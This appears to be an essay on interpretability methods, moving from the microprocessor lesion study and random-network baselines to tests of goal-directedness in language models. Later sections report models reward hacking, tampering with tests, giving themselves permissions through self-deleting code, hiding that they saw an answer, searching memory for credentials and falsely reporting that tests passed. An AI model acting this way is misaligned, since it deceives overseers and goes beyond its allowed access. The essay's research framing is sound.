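The type of damage also matters. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on instead of cutting them out. If a transistor is on throughout the start of a game anyway, forcing it on changes nothing, even if the game would crash without it. So some of the 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors may be essential, and others may not be used before the first frame. A transistor that is stuck on can also send a false signal to parts that would have worked without it. Researchers face the same problem when they choose a replacement value for an ablated part of a network.

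Neuroscientists often describe a cell with a tuning curve, which plots how its firing depends on some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted the rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightnesses, and some of the curves resembled those in papers on vision. None of the five transistors they illustrate has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The curves probably arise because the picture and the chip's work both change as a game moves from one stage to the next. A transistor that switches on often while the screen happens to be dark will appear to be tuned to darkness.

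**Regional averages.** They also averaged the switching within patches of the chip, as a scanner or a large electrode pools the activity of many cells. The averages had rhythms that differed from patch to patch and looked surprisingly like brain recordings. In the chip, these rhythms are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about it.

**Granger causality.** The next method uses these averages to infer which region influences which. It compares two predictions of a region's activity $Y$ at time $t$:

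$$Y_t = \sum_k a_k Y_{t-k} + e_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_t = \sum_k a'_k Y_{t-k} + \sum_k b_k X_{t-k} + e'_t$$

The first uses only the region's own past, and the second adds the past of another region, $X$. If the second has smaller errors, $X$ is said to "Granger-cause" $Y$. Jonas and Kording used a version that also takes the other recorded regions into account, and some of its results can be checked against the chip's design:

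| Link | Result | True design |
|---|---|---|
| Registers to accumulator (the register that collects results) | Found | Real |
| Decoder to status bits (which record facts about the last result) | Found | Real |
| One part of the decoder to the other | Found in Donkey Kong | The parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Not found in Pitfall | Real |

The results are mixed, but better than one might expect from such blurred data. The false link could have come from a shared signal, such as a clock pulse. If the signal reaches one region slightly before another, activity in the first will predict activity in the second without affecting it. The missed link may be partly a matter of definition, because the wires from the accumulator to the registers exist, but Pitfall may hardly have used them in the short stretch that Jonas and Kording analysed.

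**Finding the main patterns.** Finally, they looked for a few patterns that could be added together to reproduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors at once. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activity $X$ as a product $WH$ of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. The method is loosely related to the SAE, but they used six patterns, whereas an SAE has thousands or millions of features.

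When Jonas and Kording compared the six patterns with 25 signals known to exist in the chip, two matched the two phases of the clock that keeps the chip in step, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are important parts of the chip, but we learn little from them about how it adds two numbers or plays a game. The chip needs its clock to run any program, so the clock isn't specific to Donkey Kong or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could also recognise the patterns only because they had a list of signals to compare them with, which somebody who finds an unfamiliar pattern in a language model doesn't have.

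### Is the chip a fair test?

The study annoyed some neuroscientists. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some audience members said they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said the pair were attacking a straw man.

The obvious objection is that brains work differently from chips. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute pointed out that brains have far more redundancy, don't always respond to the same situation in the same way, and rewire themselves whenever they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware".

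Jonas and Kording accept these differences but think most make the chip the easier case. The chip has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also behaves identically every time, and the experimenter can see and change everything in it. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to expect it to do better on a brain.

That reply works for some of the methods and not for others. The errors in the tuning curves and the Granger analysis came from shared causes and changing stages, which occur in any system. But Sejnowski's point about software matters a great deal for the lesions. Nobody could have found Donkey Kong in the chip, because it wasn't there, whereas what an animal has learned to do is at least stored in the brain tissue that the experimenter damages. The lesion experiment was therefore closer to the dead salmon than it first appears,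 because the method returned 186 candidates when there was no game-specific transistor to find.

Like the chip, a language model has internal values that can be inspected and reproduced, but like a brain, it learned its abilities and can compensate for missing parts. Some of what it does also depends on the prompt, as the chip's behavior depends on the cartridge. If a prompt tells a model to play a swindler, the swindler's aim is in the prompt, and the features that become active may be general machinery for following such instructions.

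Two further objections concern the behaviour tested. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the lesion test covered only the start-up and left most of the chip's abilities untested. Jonas and Kording agree that this limited their results, and that a whole game is too complicated a behaviour. If they had made the chip repeat one operation, such as adding, lesions would have been much more informative. They reply that neuroscientists can't isolate one operation either, since even a simple task for an animal involves attention, perception, memory and movement. People who study language models can write a thousand prompts that differ in only one respect, so they have less excuse for testing a feature on three broad tasks.

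A single transistor may have been the wrong thing to damage. Destroying the console's entire graphics chip would have produced a clear deficit, from which researchers could have correctly named the chip's function. Jonas and Kording reply that knowing where a function is located is only the first step towards understanding it. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests working upwards instead. An experimenter could drive one transistor to learn how it works, then drive a handful to discover the logic gates, then impose inputs on a larger circuit and find that it adds. With the wiring diagram, this could eventually give an engineer's description of the whole chip. Benster says this is difficult to apply to a brain because we don't know what its modules are or whether it divides into modules at all, and we don't know this for a language model either.

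Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University complained to Communications of the ACM that one attempt by one small group is not comparable to a whole field working for decades and developing specialised tools and theories. This seems right. Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of standard methods, and say they could have looked for adders if they had known that chips contain them.

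Engineers who reverse-engineer chips do know this, and they get much further. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of such work, describes programs that search a chip's wiring for known types of circuit. A program can tentatively label an unknown circuit an adder and then prove mathematically that it behaves like one. It can find the registers that hold the chip's current state by searching for loops, because the next state depends on the present one. The programs produce a "sea of modules", and human experts still do most of the work of identifying the algorithm those modules carry out. The right theory therefore makes the parts recoverable, but the purpose of the whole is still the hardest thing to determine.

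*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) returns to the 6502. It changes one transistor's state, runs the simulation for another half clock tick, and checks which other transistors differ from a normal run. The resulting list of true causes and effects can be used to test methods that rely only on observation. In one stretch of activity, only about 300 of some 36,000 pairs of transistors were causally linked. At that base rate, if a method had the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the invented "seize power" feature, only 13% of the links it reported would be real.

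### Networks with random weights

An untrained language model is AI's closest equivalent to the dead salmon that neuroscientists scanned with fMRI. Its weights are random and it has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this with BERT, an older language model from Google. The researchers gave a randomised BERT 300 sentences from film reviews, partly to see whether its activity would separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Several of the main directions of variation in its layers correlated with the reviewer's opinion at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the opinion better than chance.

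The correlations arise by chance, like the salmon's apparent brain activity, and according to the paper, correction for multiple comparisons should remove them. The probe succeeds for a different reason. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers. If "awful" always enters as the same list of numbers, reviews that contain it will have something in common at every layer, and a probe can learn from the labelled examples that this shared pattern goes with bad reviews. The probe uses information that was already in the words and survived the random layers, even though the network hasn't learned that awful things are bad.

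SAEs have a similar problem. The paper cites 2025 work in which Heap and colleagues trained them on language models with random weights and got features that looked interpretable. Methods that look for circuits (small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour) can also return answers for random networks.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network. Then they randomise the weights, repeat the whole analysis, and do this $B$ times. The p-value is

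$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, a result is significant at the 5% level if no more than four of them do as well as the trained one.

Comparing a trained network with randomised versions of it can change the conclusion. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer. At no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random versions, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. In a third test, probes on a small model called Pythia had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors that represent the words before the first layer already accounted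 for about 45% of the variation in location. When the researchers randomised the layers but kept those vectors, the last layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than this, so training those layers had added something.

The film-review result means that the probe's accuracy was no evidence of learning, even though it was above chance. BERT may still have learned something about opinions. A probe on averaged activity may be a poor way to measure that, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists.

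Shuffling the labels, another baseline, shows how well a probe can do by memorising noise. It won't catch information inherited from the words, because shuffling also breaks the link between the words and the labels. Randomising a single block of layers tests what that block contributes, and a partly trained copy of the model can show when during training something appeared. For a claim about a goal, the most useful comparison is probably with the same model before the training that is supposed to have produced the goal, which is roughly what the toxic persona study used.

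All these baselines catch findings that don't depend on what the model has learned. A "deception" feature that only responds to the topic of deception would still pass them, because models learn about that topic in training.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Sometimes the method works as intended but the evidence still fits more than one explanation, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which responds to the radio and chip papers, gives the basic reason for caution, which is that a description matching only a circuit's inputs and outputs captures what the circuit computes but not how.

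*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of a network whose input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy $X$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals $X$. A researcher looks for the part of the network responsible for the output by keeping a candidate part, setting everything else to zero, and checking whether the output is still right. It is still right whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both.

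Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and nothing in the network favours one over the other. But forcing the units *up* separates the explanations. When the input is 0, they predict these outputs:

| | Nothing forced | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
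| "Only B matters" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Either is enough" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation remains. A new kind of test can rule out more explanations but cannot restore one that has already failed, which is a good reason to use both ablation and steering.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish between the possible routes, and there may be many more than two. Méloux and colleagues searched some very small networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained even when they accepted only explanations that were both accurate and as small as possible. Until somebody finds a test that distinguishes between the remaining explanations, an honest report includes all of them ("either pathway is enough to produce this").

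Some researchers object that a network implements one particular algorithm, regardless of what we can prove about it. That may well be true, but they would still need evidence to identify that algorithm.

### Networks with a known algorithm or objective

Tests on random networks can only reveal false alarms. To find out whether a method can recover something real, researchers need a network whose contents they know, as Jonas and Kording knew the chip's. They can set a small network's weights so that it carries out a chosen algorithm, which gives them an exact answer to check the method against, though such a network may be far tidier than one that learned from data. For goals, the nearest equivalent is to train a model towards a chosen objective and have a second team, who don't know the objective, try to discover it. The second team should also get models without any such objective. If a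 method indicates a hidden goal in eight out of ten models that were trained to have one, and in four out of ten that weren't, a positive result has a Bayes factor of only 2.

Unlike a chip's blueprint, a training objective doesn't fully specify the correct answer for a test. The maze network's trainers rewarded it for reaching cheese, but the mouse it controls sometimes heads for the top right corner instead. If a team examined the network and reported that it goes to the top right, a test based on the training objective would score them as wrong, even though they had found something true. The trainers therefore have to establish by experiment what the network pursues, for instance by moving the cheese, before they can use it to test other people's methods.

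## What a claim about a goal needs beyond an active feature

Moving the cheese tests whether an agent changes its route when an outcome moves. To test whether the agent acts for the sake of that outcome, experimenters can change the outcome's value, as in the lever experiment with rats. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed this method, called outcome devaluation, around 1981.

*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams made the rats dislike the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea. The rats had not felt sick after pressing the lever, so nothing had punished the pressing itself. They could know that pressing was no longer worthwhile only by combining what they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is now bad. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed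 Processes*, many later studies confirmed that moderately trained rats press less and overtrained ones do not.

Either result could mislead without a control. An animal might press less because it feels generally unwell or full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by letting mice fill up before the test, either on the flavour they had earned with the lever or on one they had only had elsewhere. Mice with limited training pressed less after the earned flavour than after the other, which fullness alone can't explain. An animal might also keep pressing because it never learned that the food was bad. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* pressed the lever as usual but checked the food tray less often, which showed that they had learned this.

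Brain lesions can separate the two causes of pressing. In 2005 Henry Yin, Bernard Balleine and colleagues damaged the inner part of rats' dorsal striatum. The rats still pressed for food, but devaluing the food no longer made them press less. A year earlier the group had damaged the outer part, and those rats stayed sensitive to the food's value even after training that gave other rats a habit. Someone who only watched a rat press could not tell which system was controlling it.

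The length of training doesn't show whether a behavior is goal-directed or habitual either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after drinking their fill of it. Sanne de Wit's group tried five times to induce habits in people through long training and failed each time. In one of these experiments, from *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, people cut their responses by 74% when the outcome had lost its value and by 2% when it had not. Longer training made no significant difference, though the evidence against an effect was weak (Bayes factor 1.77).

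### Devaluing an outcome for an AI agent

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out a version of this test for AI agents, which they have not yet run:

1. Use rewards to train an agent to respond to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
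3. Test the agent without feedback.
4. If the network has a separable pathway from cue to response, silence it and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again.

The last step resembles Yin's lesions. Schulz and Scheuber give it the most weight because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways.

Unlike a rat, a language model has read many descriptions of people giving up pointless work and of people unable to break a habit, so it might produce either result by continuing a familiar story. Schulz and Scheuber would check this with a "told copy", which is told the training history but not trained. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the result is not evidence that training produced a goal or a habit.

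*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests parts of goal pursuit. To test sensitivity to the route, it changes an agent's environment and checks whether the agent's behaviour still serves the goal. It also tests the agent's abilities separately, because an agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer to changing an outcome's value, because the agents had to switch between goals. The more time they spent on an instrumental goal, the further their stated goals drifted from the assigned one, usually towards a mixture of the two. This resembles the effect of overtraining, but the agents may have misread what their instructions now required.

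### Desperate, or running out of options?

A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to interpret a signal even when it appears at the right moments. Anthropic published the model's system card (a long safety report) in April 2026. Researchers had tracked the model's emotion vectors through long transcripts. Each vector came from stories about characters with that emotion.

In one transcript, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, fell when it settled for a trivial special case, and rose again when it doubted that this would work. In another, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the vector's activation rose gradually while the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". In some cases such a rise came before reward hacking. Anthropic suggested that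 representations of negative emotion may lead to some undesirable behaviour.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that the vectors track situations instead. Stories about desperate people are usually about people with few options left, so a vector built from them will capture the shortage of options as well as the feeling. The model may then do what typically comes next in such a situation. Steering with the vector would still change the model's behaviour, because it would also push the model towards representing that situation.

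Most of the results fit both hypotheses:

| Result | If the vectors track emotions | If they track situations |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" rises with failure and falls once the model finds a way out, even by cheating | Desperation builds up and is relieved | Options run out and then one appears |
| "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rise as the model presents an incorrect proof | The model treats the work as a success | The model is now presenting finished work |
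| Steering towards "desperate" increases cheating, sometimes with calm-sounding text | An emotion can affect choices without affecting tone | The push changed the represented situation |
| Steering towards "peaceful" increases destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission | Calm removes hesitation | The model continues as a competent agent with a clear path |

The argument for using emotion terms is that one familiar concept applies across very different settings. In Anthropic's earlier steering tests, for example, the "desperate" vector affected both blackmail and cheating.

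Peiris relies most on a tension between two findings. Negative emotions precede reward hacking, but steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", which are character traits rather than emotions, had the same effect. A single explanation would cover all five if each puts the model into a context that calls for care. Anthropic's explanation is that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it deliberate first.

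Peiris also treats the satisfaction with a wrong proof and the calm-sounding cheating as evidence against the emotion hypothesis. This evidence is weaker, because people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and some desperate people sound calm. As Peiris objects, a defender of the emotion hypothesis could explain each new result with a different emotion, which would make the hypothesis hard to refute. But the situation hypothesis is just as flexible, since one can nearly always describe a situation that fits the result.

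### The proposed test

Peiris therefore proposes examining the same episodes with both emotion vectors and SAE features. Anthropic had reported only one of the two for the most worrying episodes, in which early versions of the model covered up what they had done.

In one of these, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that then deleted itself. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database and submitted it, but widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation or avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups, but the system card gives no emotion readings for these episodes. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while these features were active, they would not measure what matters for safety.

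That result would matter in practice, because a monitor that checked only for desperation would miss a calm cover-up. But we would learn little from it about reward hacking, where desperation could still play a part.

The reverse test is to look at SAE features during the failed tasks. Peiris argues that if features associated with reward hacking become active before "desperate" rises, or at the same time, then desperation merely accompanies the situation. The order alone can't show this, because a person in a burning building notices the blocked exits before panicking, and the panic may still affect what they do next. To separate the effects of the reward-hacking features from those of "desperate", researchers would have to change one while holding the other steady.

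### Splitting the signal

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues came close to doing this in November in *Breaking Bad* (2026). They had three openly available models write 1,774 stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and avoided emotional words. The researchers took the difference in average activity between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness".

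They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, then fell almost to its level on solvable tasks. When they compared a run that cheated with one that didn't, the rise was larger in the cheating run 77% of the time. But no level predicted cheating, since 73% of the runs that didn't cheat also reached the level at which others did.

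To see what the direction contained, they split it into two parts at right angles. If $P$ is the projection onto the space covered by 53 emotion vectors, then

$$v = \underbrace{Pv}_{\text{mood}} + \underbrace{(v - Pv)}_{\text{task}}$$

The mood part made up 34% of the squared length. On one task, they steered against each part and against several other directions at the same strength:

| Direction subtracted | Share of runs with cheating |
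|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| "Nostalgia" | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task part of task badness | 70% |
| "Desperation" | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Mood part of task badness | 33% |

A random direction made no difference. The task part, which lies outside the emotion vectors, still reduced cheating, as the situation hypothesis predicts, but not much more than "nostalgia" did. The mood part reduced cheating far more, which favours the emotion hypothesis. But the emotion vectors may also contain information about situations, so the mood part may not be purely mood. The result counts against the simplest version of each hypothesis.

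It is unclear how well these results carry over to Claude, because the three models differ from one another. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it reduced cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, steering changed cheating on one benchmark but not on another, whose instructions didn't make clear what counted as cheating. In Qwen, the steering was about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack, so ordinary variation in this direction probably explains only part of the cheating.

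When pushed twice as hard, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

The signal could also measure progress. Han and colleagues, whose work Williams (2026) discusses in *Do bots feel bad?*, trained a small model on a text-based maze in which one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. The difference in activity between the two outcomes also tracked success on unrelated problems, such as mathematics questions. Han's group describes this difference as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

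A signal of this kind would rise and fall much as "desperate" does, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's goals. Qwen might cheat because it aims to pass the tests, to please the user or to finish the task, and task badness would rise in all three cases. To distinguish these goals, researchers could tell the agent partway through that the tests no longer count but that the user still needs working code. An agent that aims only to pass the tests should then stop tampering with them.

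### Proposed standards

Several groups have proposed rules for moving from findings like these to claims about what a network is doing. Hu and colleagues credit Vilas and colleagues (2024) with a high-level framework, but think that the field still lacks a general logic of inference. Their own principles ask researchers to:

- consider how far a finding depends on the way they measured it;
- treat the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis;
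- distinguish information that a network represents from information it uses;
- distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does;
- work out how the parts depend on one another;
- check what stays the same across conditions and versions of the network.

Knowing that a feature affects a model's behavior isn't enough to establish its role, as a feature in Mythos Preview shows. The feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, and so did turning it up. With the feature down, the model worked by ordinary means without considering the search, while with it up, the model often declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. An experimenter who steered in only one direction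 would have learned that the feature affects the searching but drawn the wrong conclusion about its role.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on rival explanations. Researchers should state in advance which questions an explanation has to answer (such as "what happens if we raise this feature?"), which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. An explanation $e$ then gets the score

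$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ gives})\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen mix of questions, $D$ measures the size of each mistake, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Suppose that the emotion hypothesis mispredicts cheating rates by 6 percentage points on average over ten interventions, and the situation hypothesis by 7. If the uncertainty is 3 points, researchers should report both. An intervention for which the two predict rates 40 points apart would be worth far more than repeating the first ten. The paper accepts that researchers could choose questions that suit their favourite explanation. It requires them to declare the choice so that readers can judge it.

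Schulz and Scheuber require the most evidence, because they want to know when a machine's state can stand in for a human psychiatric process. They say researchers must show that the machine's history caused the state, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that it fits one theory of the human process better than rival theories.

Their model for the last requirement is learned helplessness. After animals receive shocks they can't escape, they fail to escape later shocks that they could. For decades researchers thought the animals had learned that their actions were useless. A rival theory was that passivity is the default and having control suppresses it. Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could end their shocks. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the rival theory predicted.

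Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies and found that none had tested whether a model was merely extrapolating from its training text. Steering avoids part of this problem, because the model reads the same text whether or not it is steered. But a steering vector built from stories about desperate people might make the model play a desperate character, so researchers would have to test for that separately.

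Their full standard is stricter than a claim about a goal requires, since a model could pursue power in a way unlike any human. But only their proposal includes changing what an outcome is worth. A study that followed the principles of Hu and colleagues could establish exactly what a feature contributes to a lie without showing the lie's purpose.

### How far the lessons from brains carry over

Many of the difficulties in neuroscience come from limited access. A rat that has learned to dislike a food cannot go back to its earlier state, so experimenters usually compare different rats. Researchers can copy a network and devalue the outcome for only one of the copies, which until then have identical histories. They can also train a new copy without the part of the history they suspect. They still need repeated runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

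Only people who can work directly with the network have this advantage. Peiris could specify a test for Mythos Preview, but running it requires access to the model's internal activity. Even Anthropic ran its analyses of destructive actions and cover-ups on earlier versions of the model. It also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed in the later stages of training, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

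A complete recording of a network's activity doesn't provide the right categories for interpreting it. The emotion vectors came from a list of 171 emotion words, and Peiris points out that they can't detect anything at right angles to all the vectors. What they do detect may not match the words either. When researchers compared the vectors' activity with Claude models' task preferences, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.43 for an emotion's intensity but only from −0.14 to 0.22 for its pleasantness. A vector named after a pleasant emotion may therefore mostly measure engagement. A complete recording also doesn't show whether to look for a goal in one feature, a group of features or the way activity changes over a whole task.

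A language model may also recognise an experiment. In automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected an evaluation in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary internal use. Suppressing the internal activity linked to this suspicion in an earlier version modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. An agent in a devaluation test might likewise stop pursuing the worthless outcome because it has guessed what the experimenters are looking for, and still pursue it elsewhere.
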